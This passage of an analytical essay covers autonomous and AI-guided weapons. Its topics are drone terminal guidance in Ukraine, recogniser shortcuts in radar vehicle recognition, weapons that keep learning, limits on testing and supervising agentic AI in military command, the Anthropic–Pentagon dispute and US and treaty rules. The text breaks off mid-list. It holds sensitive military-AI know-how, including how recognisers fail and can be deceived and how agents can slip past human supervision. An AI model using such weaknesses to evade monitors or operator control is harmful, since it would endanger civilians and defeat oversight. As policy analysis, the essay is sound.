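At first, operators steered most small attack drones in Ukraine by radio while watching a video feed. Jamming breaks the radio link, often before the drone reaches its target. Some armies now connect drones to their operators by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect but which adds weight and shortens the range. Another solution is to have the drone steer itself at the end of the flight.

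With terminal guidance, the operator selects a target on the screen and locks the software onto it. The software finds the same object in each new image and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link fails. Under the ICRC's definition, this does not make the drone an autonomous weapon.

This technology is now in wide use. Ukrainian troops have drones that lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres by themselves, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. The website Trench Art dates its large-scale use on Ukraine's small short-range drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by Russian forces, in which a Ukrainian drone loses its signal and continues towards its target.

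Russia uses a similar method on the Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. The fullest account is *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on open sources and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. After an operator locks on, the Molniya's software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it as a tank or anything else. CSIS found this basic guidance on every mass-produced version and reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025. The launch figure does not measure how often the drones hit what the operator chose.

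The record on accuracy is mixed. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a Russian Lancet drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle in January 2024 but turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. More than a year and a half later, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) reported that Ukraine's AI drones still could not reliably hit moving targets. Trench Art's account suggests that the technology has since improved enough to solve much of the jamming problem, but does not show how often a lock fails.

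Manufacturers' claims need separate checking. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, says the drone has hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, and reports of its upgrades describe better automatic guidance. Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of one such strike told CSIS that the Lancet's path looked more like a human pilot's. The Lancet may have hit its target with little help from the software.

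With terminal guidance, the operator chooses the target, but if the lock fails the weapon can still kill someone nobody chose. If the Lancet had turned towards a civilian car instead of debris, the operator's choice of an armoured vehicle would not have protected the people in the car.

### Drones that search for a target

Adding target-recognition software makes the boundary less clear. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a Ukrainian operator called Mex said he could set an approximate point several kilometres away and the drone would home in once it detected the target. Its software can recognise cars, trucks and motorcycles, all of which civilians also use. The software and the flight may be the same whether the drone is finding a particular truck that Mex has already seen or selecting one itself because he knows only that trucks use the road.

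An operator may also approve a target that the software found first. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, no operator needed"), a Radio Svoboda report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), quotes a user who says the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and draw a box around it when the operator may not see it at all. An operator who then presses the button has formally made the choice but has little means of checking the software's identification. Removing the button press would take only a small software change.

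In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a developer from Ukraine's National Guard said the available systems could perform particular tasks, such as tracking and terminal guidance, but were not fully independent. Another National Guard developer said Ukraine and Russia already had the capability for more but were not using it widely.

CSIS concludes that Russia's V2U drone is probably fully autonomous and that it uses a neural network to search for vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile networks. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have steered them or called them off.

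The best evidence that a drone searches for its own targets is the recognition software on board. A missing modem does not prove it, because the drone could fly to a fixed point by comparing the ground with stored images, as American Tomahawk missiles could in the 1980s. The Tomahawk example comes from *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a November 2026 Ukrainian investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. It treats Russian weapons that keep their lock on a target after losing contact as an established threat, but attributes the reports of weapons that search for and choose their own targets to Ukrainian intelligence.

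CSIS also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as autonomous target selection, but the drones recovered over the next two months still had modems, so a human operator could have redirected the group. CSIS also says it cannot confirm its inference that V2Us recognise one another by markings on their wings.

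### The Zaporizhzhia strike

In the best-documented case, a Russian drone attack on 6 July 2026 killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

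Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation that made the case public, reports that the drone was one of about six Molniyas, none of which was transmitting. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras and small Nvidia computers costing a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian experts read the unencrypted data on one of these computers and said it contained images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of objects the drone would attack.

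Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article did not show the one that killed the three people. The account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Still, the hardware, the missing antennas and the recognition code together are much stronger evidence than a manufacturer's brochure.

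Headlines such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) leave out the operator's apparent role. Ukrainian officials and experts believe that an operator chose the petrol station and the software was meant to choose an object there, probably a propane tank. The UN chair's reading might exclude such a weapon, since the attackers had already identified a particular place. The ICRC's definition would probably include it, because the software selected the object to strike. The Molniya that CSIS described only followed an object that an operator had locked onto, so the same cheap airframe can apparently select its own target when fitted with a different computer and software.

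According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded nearby without reaching a propane tank. Better recognition would not have prevented that. Whether a petrol station is a lawful target depends on how people are using it, for instance to fuel army vehicles, and recognising a propane tank provides no evidence of that. Before launch, whoever sent the drone had to judge whether the station was a lawful target and how many people might be there.

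### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine's official position is that people must make every decision to strike. In July 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then a Ukrainian government minister, acknowledged that fully autonomous drones might still be years away, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. A year later, after losing his post as defence minister, he said Ukraine had already used strikes on occupied Crimea to test a drone that chose its own targets without a radio link, but it was not yet in mass production, according to the interview *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*. Fedorov was in a position to know, but he was also promoting the technology, and he gave no figures for what the drones hit or missed.

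An earlier test is much less certain. The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that in mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, ten Ukrainian drones cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed this. If it is true, the drones attacked people, the targets that demand the most judgement. The account does not indicate whether they could recognise a soldier who was wounded or surrendering.

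### Does the evidence support Arkin?

The evidence from Ukraine is mostly about whether drones reach their targets despite jamming. Testing Arkin's claim would require comparing the number of civilians harmed per strike by drones that choose targets with the number harmed by human pilots in similar places. None of these accounts includes that comparison.

They do show that armies are adopting autonomy for a different reason from Arkin's. His cautious robot would hold fire when unsure, and a drone that costs a few hundred dollars could do the same, since losing it would matter little. But recognition software typically produces a score, and somebody has to choose how high the score must be before the drone attacks. A high threshold spares more civilians but lets more enemy vehicles escape. An army that has lost many drones to jamming may prefer a low threshold, and a machine without fear will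 apply it as consistently as it would a high one.

The Ukrainian evidence doesn't refute Arkin either. Small recognisers on cheap computers are a poor test of what more capable systems might do, and he never said that the weapons of the 2020s would outperform soldiers. If the drones in the May 2025 incident selected and attacked a gathering that included civilians, they did the opposite of what he proposed, but apparently nobody had designed them to apply the law.

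An army could test his claim without giving a machine control of a weapon. It could run the software on the same video that human pilots were watching, record when the software and the pilots would each have attacked, and have lawyers review the decisions without knowing which were the machine's. The review would show whether the software or the pilots made more mistakes in clear cases. The lawyers would first have to agree on what counted as a mistake in disputed cases, such as a white flag above a trench.

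## What changes when nobody can explain the system's decisions?

Breadth is how much a weapon has to judge, and opacity is how hard it is for its users and reviewers to understand, predict or explain what it does. A weapon can pose either difficulty without the other, but Russia's V2U drone, which probably searches for its own targets, seems to combine them. Whether the vehicles it finds are lawful targets depends on who is using them, and it finds them with a neural network, which nobody can check by reading it.

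### Breadth and opacity

The table gives an example of each combination, with the evidence that people can still gather about it.

| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A fixed speed gate, which lets a gun fire only at objects within a range of speeds. Reviewers can read the rule, prove that the software obeys it and test it on both sides of each limit. | A neural network that recognises one type of vehicle. Testers can measure its errors in chosen conditions and experiment on its inputs. A monitor can enforce a zone and a deadline. |
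| Broad | A long but readable set of rules for judging whether a lorry is carrying soldiers. Reviewers can read each rule and prove some facts about the whole set, but trials cover few of the situations it may meet. | A general AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps. Testers can sample its behaviour on particular tasks and keep records of what it did. A monitor can still enforce a zone and a deadline. |

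If the speed gate lets a gun fire at the wrong object, investigators can look up the recorded speed and see why.

The rule set is easy to inspect but hard to get right. A reviewer might find a rule that counts driving without lights as a hostile sign, and delete it. But thirty yes/no conditions have 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, so an officer who understands every rule may still be unable to predict what the system will do on a particular road on a given night, even though an investigator with enough time could trace any one decision. The rules also cannot account for facts that the sensors don't measure, such as who is in the lorry.

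The network's task is easy to state, and testers can find the right answer by inspecting the vehicle. But an engineer who reads the numbers set in training will not find a rule such as "has a turret", and has no written description of a tank with which to prove the network correct.

People have the weakest evidence about an agent, because it has no short list of rules to read and there is often no agreed right answer to test its decisions against.

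### How a recogniser can pass its tests and fail elsewhere

Training adjusts a network's numbers until it labels a set of example images correctly. This process doesn't indicate which part of an image is the vehicle. If every picture of a tank comes from a grassy field and every picture of a lorry from a gravel yard, the network can label them all correctly by recognising grass and gravel. Testers often use pictures set aside from the same collection, so the shortcut also works in the test, but a network that relies on it will label a lorry on grass as a tank.

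Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, looked for such shortcuts in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which show the ground by night and through cloud. MSTAR, a public collection of images of ten types of military vehicle, has been the standard test for more than 25 years. A modern network labelled 99.1% of its test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network on the thin border that remained. It still labelled 73.3% correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

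This shows that the backgrounds reveal much of the answer, but not that a network relies on them when the vehicle is also visible. To test that, Shaya used a newer collection that *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced, which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network trained on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and then had to identify vehicles in a city, a factory and woodland. Random guessing would have scored 2.5%.

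| What the network saw | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| The vehicle and the ground close to it | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| The background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In the new scenes, the network was more accurate when Shaya removed most of the background, so the background had been causing some of its errors. Other problems remained, because accuracy still fell to 30.8% with most of the background removed. Trees and buildings can hide a vehicle from radar or mix their own echoes with the vehicle's.

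The error rate on whole images rose from 3.2% to 77.2%. More trials in the familiar scenes would only have measured the misleading 3.2% more precisely. The test counts mistaking one model of van for another as an error, so these figures are not rates of false engagement. A weapon that only had to tell tanks from vans might do much better.

Other networks had the same difficulty. *ATRNet-STAR* compares ten methods, all of which lost most of their accuracy in the new scenes. The method that scored highest in familiar conditions, at 96.4%, fell to 19.5% and came fifth. The method that scored highest in the new scenes, at 33.6%, had come fifth in familiar conditions. An army that chose a recogniser by its score in familiar conditions would therefore have passed over the one that performed best in the new scenes. Even the new scenes were fairly easy, since the team collected most of its data on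 calm nights without rain.

A change in viewing angle also matters. Shaya's networks averaged 57% when the nearest angle in the training images was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

Shaya's most worrying result for weapons concerns gaps in the training images. In one test with a 45-degree gap, a network trained without images of any vehicle from the new angle identified 22.4% correctly. Shaya then added training images from that angle for 30 vehicle types but not the other ten. Accuracy on those ten fell to 9.0%, and the network labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30. Accuracy on the 30 was a reasonable 68.6%, so a user might think the network was working. The network could not label an image "unknown". A weapon with this fault would not hold fire when it encountered an unfamiliar civilian vehicle, and might identify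 it as a military one.

These experiments mostly used one network design and a limited number of training images, and better designs can lose much less on unfamiliar data. *SULAND v2* (2026) compares detectors that find landmines on the ground in colour images from drones and ground robots. Every detector did worse on unfamiliar data, but the one that held up best only fell from 0.880 to 0.799 on a standard score where 1 is perfect. The loss depended more on the detector's design than on its size. Finding a mine is a different task from telling 40 vehicles apart, so the two results don't show how much performance a weapon would lose. An army would have to measure that for its own recogniser and surroundings.

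Shaya found the background shortcut without being able to interpret the network. Each test blanks out parts of the images and takes only two extra training runs, and a reviewer could require it before approving a weapon. Such tests make a network somewhat easier to understand, but they reveal only the shortcuts that somebody thinks to look for.

An enemy may also try to deceive a recogniser by changing how objects or their surroundings appear. Engineers know to worry about the speed measurement in a speed gate, but nobody has a full list of the features that affect a network's output, or of the ways an enemy might exploit them.

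### Is using an unexplainable weapon blind firing?

The ICRC considers some opaque weapons unlawful under existing law. Customary law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. To direct an autonomous weapon, people need to know what will cause it to strike. If its design prevents them from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, the ICRC argues that using it is "tantamount to blind firing".

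Calling a weapon indiscriminate by nature is a stronger charge than calling a particular attack indiscriminate. A commander can avoid an indiscriminate attack by choosing a better time or place, but such a weapon is unlawful wherever anyone uses it. The ICRC's test is whether people could use the weapon lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances, so operating limits might affect the result. A network that recognises vehicles well only in open desert would fail if its users expected to take it everywhere, but might pass if they could activate it only in open desert.

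It remains unclear how much opacity is too much. The ICRC's legal argument concerns weapons whose output people cannot "understand, predict or explain", which could mean they can do none of the three. Its proposed treaty ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "and" explain, which could mean a weapon is banned if people fail at any one. If testers can accurately predict a recogniser's error rate but cannot explain individual errors, the recogniser might be allowed under the first wording and banned under the second, depending on what "sufficiently" requires.

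The ICRC also doubts that commanders could anticipate the effects of complex swarms well enough, because they could predict a swarm's behaviour only as a range of probabilities. But probability alone cannot be the problem, because gunners know only how widely their shells scatter, not where each one will land, and nobody calls artillery indiscriminate for that reason alone. Gunners have good reason to expect a similar scatter next week in another valley, but Shaya's results show why nobody can assume such consistency of a learned recogniser.

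One reply to the ICRC is that armies already rely on decision-makers whose workings nobody can inspect. Lundgren and Wood point out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, read literally, also covers combat dogs and even individual soldiers. They are criticising the definition and take no side on opaque weapons, but the comparison is useful. Officers trust soldiers and dogs because of their training and past behaviour, without being able to read their brains. If that is enough, a good measured record should be enough for a machine too, whether or not anyone can explain its output.

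Requiring a weapon's decisions to be explainable could lead to more deaths if a target recogniser that nobody can explain made one mistake in ten thousand encounters and an explainable one made one in a hundred. An explanation is also of little use if it is wrong or comes too late.

However, the comparison is weaker than it looks. An officer can ask a soldier beforehand what he would do if a lorry appeared beside a school, and correct a bad answer. Officers also share most of a soldier's knowledge of the world, so they know without testing him that a soldier who recognises a lorry on gravel will recognise it on grass. A dog's decisions are harder to understand than a soldier's, but its handler usually gives it a small task and stays close by, rather than letting it choose whom to attack across hundreds of square kilometres.

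So measured reliability can answer the blind-firing argument, but only for the conditions tested. An opaque weapon therefore needs operating limits closer to its test conditions than a simple trigger does. On this view, a network that identifies one class of warship in open water could be acceptable after thorough trials there, but using it in a crowded port would be close to blind firing until someone had tested it there too.

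A readable rule can help keep an opaque component within those conditions. Shaya suggests one for radar images. The radar's angle is always known, so software could pass an image to a human analyst whenever the training data had no images of a possible vehicle type from a similar angle. Nobody would need to understand the network for this to work. But no instrument measures how far a street differs from the streets in the training images, so a rule like this would miss many unfamiliar situations.

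### Learning after activation

A neural network's parameters can stay fixed once training ends, so that the weapon in the field is the one testers examined. If the weapon kept learning after activation, its parameters would change during the mission.

Suppose that, after each strike, a munition-carrying drone gives more weight to features shared by the objects it has struck. If it hits a farm lorry by mistake and nobody corrects it, it becomes more likely to strike the next farm lorry, although the officer who activated it has changed nothing. The ICRC warns that such a weapon could apply force in circumstances and ways its user did not foresee, and concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

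Many defenders of autonomous weapons also reject weapons that keep learning in use, because such learning undermines their best argument, that a good test record can replace an explanation. That argument works only if the record describes the weapon in use. If a weapon passed 3,000 trials and then updated itself after each of twenty encounters, the mission would involve twenty untested versions. Lundgren and Wood write that systems which learn in real time and may alter their own programs "almost certainly" cannot get the testing that armed forces require. They therefore object to definitions of "autonomous" that include such learning, since these would make every autonomous weapon unacceptable before the debate had started.

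The comparison with people is less helpful for weapons that learn during a battle, because officers can talk to their soldiers and find out what they have learned. A monitor could keep a learning weapon inside its zone and stop it at its deadline, but the weapon's choice of targets within those limits would still be untested.

Learning between missions avoids this problem because engineers can collect recordings, retrain the network, test the new version and freeze its parameters before anyone activates it. This takes time, which is a disadvantage when an enemy changes its vehicles or tactics every few weeks. An army in a hurry may be tempted to skip the tests, and it would then have no better evidence for the new version than for a weapon that had retrained itself.

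### AI agents in command and control

A general AI agent can change without being retrained, because it may store notes from earlier work and act on them later. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much testing can show about agents that help commanders plan operations, share information and allocate forces. Armed forces are already adopting such agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

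Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, and agents weaken all eight.

| What established testing assumes | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | It combines its tools in ways nobody listed |
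| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| The set of connected systems stays fixed | It may gain tools or work with new agents after approval |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences can grow |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody changes the system | Its memory changes its behaviour without any new software |
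| The objective stays fixed | It may reorder its priorities as the situation develops |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents exchange messages whose content nobody specified |
| A person can supervise the system | Its behaviour is hard to follow and may leave too little time to intervene |

One of their scenarios shows why the first assumption matters. An agent that allocates forces proposes to move a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and to move the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Testers who sort proposals by type would put both under "unit reassignment" and might test only the harmless one. Sorting by type works much better for a speed gate, which treats all objects within its limits alike.

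The fifth assumption fails in a scenario about ships. An agent maintains a shared picture of the sea that mixes its own inferences with what the sensors observed. It passes this picture to each new watch, and the incoming officer cannot tell the two apart. The agent's behaviour now depends on memories it did not have when testers examined it, but current procedures would not call for another test because nobody has installed new software.

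Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into three parts: a claim about it, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Agents mainly weaken the argument, so a programme could pass every required test and still lack grounds for expecting the same behaviour in service.

Richard and colleagues find that public testing practice does not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but could support narrower ones if the methods mature. For example, testers might show that an agent can be trusted in one defined role and context, or measure how much its results vary from run to run. They might also show that reviewers can spot an unsafe step even when the final answer looks sensible, or that software checks the most consequential actions against written rules before the agent takes them. Some of this evidence would have to come from monitoring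 the agent in service, and it would need an expiry date. Richard and colleagues leave the question of how to restore effective human supervision for later research.

The study's conclusions rest mainly on documents and reasoning rather than trials of agents, and classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. The study concerns command systems and excludes narrow rule-based systems, classical machine learning, and generative AI that gives a single answer without remembering earlier ones, so it is not evidence against Phalanx or a simple vehicle recogniser.

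Agents could still affect narrow weapons indirectly. If an agent proposed the search area for a munition and a busy officer approved it without checking, the munition might stay within its limits even though nobody had good evidence that those limits were right.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, quarrelled publicly over whether general AI models are fit to control weapons. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told his department in January to write an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. On 24 February he met Anthropic's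 chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the clause.

On 26 February, Amodei refused to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons, arguing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that today's most capable systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops. He supported the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and did not reject fully autonomous ones in principle, writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He said the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to make them more reliable. He also accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

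Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models "for any lawful purpose". Emil Michael, the under secretary who replied to Amodei on social media, called him "a liar" with a "God complex" and accused him of wanting "to personally control the U.S military". The dispute raised a serious question about whether a supplier should be able to forbid lawful uses.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons was that the technology was not ready, though his statement gave no failure rates. Michael's reply, as Fortune quoted it, was about who should decide and did not claim that Claude was reliable enough. Even if a government is right to insist on making the decision, it could decide badly.

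Agreeing on "lawful" uses would not have settled the matter either. If the ICRC is right, the law already forbids weapons whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain, so a contract that allows any lawful use would not allow them. But this would protect civilians only if the Pentagon's lawyers accepted the ICRC's reading and applied it to the model in question.

The wording of the exception was also a problem. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely", which might not include a missile-defence gun with an operator watching. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and that imprecise language stops companies and citizens from seeing what their positions would entail.

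On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in California found one of the designations to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

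On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, holding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in the continued use of Claude. The ruling concerned a procurement security law and did not decide whether a general AI model is reliable enough to control a weapon. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, expected the full court to rehear the case.

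## Which rules require autonomous weapons to be narrow?

A contract that allows "any lawful use" of an AI model restricts weapons only as far as the law does, and the law sets few explicit limits on autonomous functions. Most rules in force let each state decide how narrow a weapon must be. The Convention on Cluster Munitions is much more exact, although its negotiators were concerned with unexploded bomblets rather than autonomy.

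### A definition in numbers

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, bans its members from using weapons that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. One American artillery shell of this type, the M483A1, releases 88 grenades, and any that fail to explode can kill people years later. Article 2 exempts a weapon only if it meets all five of these conditions:

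- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Its designers made each submunition to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each also has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out for good.

The first condition limits the weapon to nine strikes, and the second excludes grenades that weigh a few hundred grams. The third requires each submunition to respond to a particular object instead of exploding wherever it lands, and the last two limit how long it stays dangerous.

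BONUS and SMArt 155, the artillery shells that search for armoured vehicles, release only two submunitions each and qualify for the exemption. The American CBU-105 bomb does not qualify, although its warheads also search for vehicles. It drops ten canisters that release a total of 40 warheads, and both numbers are too high.

The conditions apply to each shell, not to the whole attack. Six guns firing four BONUS shells each would put 48 submunitions in the air. Unlike the 1996 protocol on mines, the treaty sets no maximum failure rate for the self-destruct mechanism. The exemption also does not limit where a crew may fire or specify who must watch.

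Negotiators could agree on these exact figures because they were dealing with one family of weapons and one well-documented harm. The same figures would make little sense for autonomous weapons in general. A limit of nine strikes would be very loose for a drone attacking vehicles in a town, but could prevent a warship from defending itself against a tenth missile.

### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

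A state may not use a weapon that its reviewers find would be unlawful in all circumstances, but they can approve it with conditions if it would be unlawful only in some. For example, they might approve a missile-defence gun for use in open water with an operator at the console, but forbid its automatic mode near an airport. Legal review can therefore make a function narrow even though Article 36 sets no limit on area, time or targets.

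To attach sensible conditions, reviewers need to know:

- what the sensors measure, and what will make the weapon fire;
- which targets the armed forces expect to attack, and which civilians and civilian objects are likely to be nearby;
- how often the weapon made false engagements in tests under similar conditions;
- what its operators can see, and how long they have to stop it;
- which later changes would require another review.

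Engineers can answer most of this for a simple gun. For a neural network that recognises vehicles, reviewers would need test results from each kind of place where the army plans to use it.

Changes made after a weapon is approved are a common difficulty for legal review. A later version of the Phalanx could fire at small craft, but lawyers who reviewed the original would have had little reason to think about fishing boats. States generally accept that a substantial modification calls for a new review, but Article 36 does not define "substantial". If an army treats new target-recognition software as routine maintenance, its lawyers may never review it.

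Networks of weapons make it harder to decide what to review. The UN definition covers weapons and components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In the EJIL: Talk! article, Sari describes a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the earlier wording would have excluded the station. The chair thought the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts it and suggests that states might now have to review sensors and software just because they can contribute to an autonomous attack.

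A network with five sensors, four analysis programs and six launchers, any of which can work together, would have 120 possible chains from sensor to launcher. Reviewers could examine each component and still miss a fault that arises only in one of the combinations.

Article 36 also relies on states to review their own weapons and does not require them to publish the results. Two governments can buy the same weapon and approve it under very different conditions.

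### The Pentagon's directive

US Directive 3000.09 is one of the most detailed national policies on autonomous weapons. It sets requirements for design and testing, and requires approval from senior officials for some weapons, but it doesn't ban any type outright.

Tests must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it is robust enough to minimize failures and their consequences. They must also show that it completes engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match what its commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must stop or get more input from the operator before continuing.

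This last rule requires limits on time and area but sets no maximum for either. If a commander intends a weapon to search a whole province for a month, a weapon that stays inside the province and stops when the month ends meets the requirement. The directive mainly prevents a weapon from doing more than its users intended. The "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and the commander's duties under the law of war limit what users may intend it to do.

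The senior review happens twice, before formal development and before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, together with the under secretary for research before development and the one for acquisition before fielding. Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, provided they have no autonomous mode;
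- supervised autonomous weapons that protect crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, or bases with people on site, by firing at equipment during sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that fire at equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Phalanx on a warship and Trophy on a crewed tank appear to fit the second group. The original Harpy would need senior review because it attacks without supervision, and a sentry gun would need it if it selected people as targets. The policy therefore gives weapons with narrow functions a shorter approval process.

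The exemptions are still looser than they may appear. The directive's word for equipment, "materiel", covers more than military objectives by nature. It also covers civilian speedboats and pickup trucks. A supervised gun defending an uncrewed vessel can also travel wherever the vessel goes, and nobody is on board to notice if it enters a fishing ground.

The first exemption depends on what counts as a specific group of targets. The directive gives examples such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

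A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in twenty minutes, so by then the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. That circle may also contain other tanks, perhaps friendly ones. A weapon that searches it for "the same" tanks is doing much the same job as one that searches for any tank, but it would avoid senior review if officials treated it as semi-autonomous.

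A weapon's modes also matter more than the way soldiers normally use it. Just Security cites the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If the drone has a mode for selecting and attacking targets by itself, it would not qualify for the first exemption, even if soldiers were ordered never to use that mode.

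A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures fundamentally alter its intended use. This is a better safeguard than a single approval, although somebody still has to decide when a change is fundamental.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. Keeping the legal review is useful because urgency does not make an unlawful weapon lawful. But the senior review covers matters that the legal review may not, such as whether training and operating procedures are ready, and an army in a hurry is likely to have done less to prepare them.

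Just Security interprets the policy to mean that US forces currently lack authority to deploy offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It adds that no reports suggest otherwise, but that the Pentagon has not directly confirmed this. The directive would allow such weapons if officials approved them.

### The 2026 revision

In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to American policy.

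The memorandum directs national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It requires commanders to remain accountable. It sets no limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, area or duration, so the Pentagon could tighten or loosen the current rules and still comply.

Its definition of robustness doesn't suit narrow weapons well. It defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That is useful for a radar in unexpected rain, but the safest behaviour for a munition that has drifted out of its permitted zone is usually to stop attacking, however well its sensors still work.

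### The Senate's draft rules

Much of the Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would repeat existing policy. Its requirement to test weapons against adaptive enemies, for example, closely follows the directive. The draft matters mainly because it would put such rules into statute, so an administration could no longer rewrite them without Congress.

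According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also write the senior review process into law. It would require weapons to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, with adequate monitoring data;
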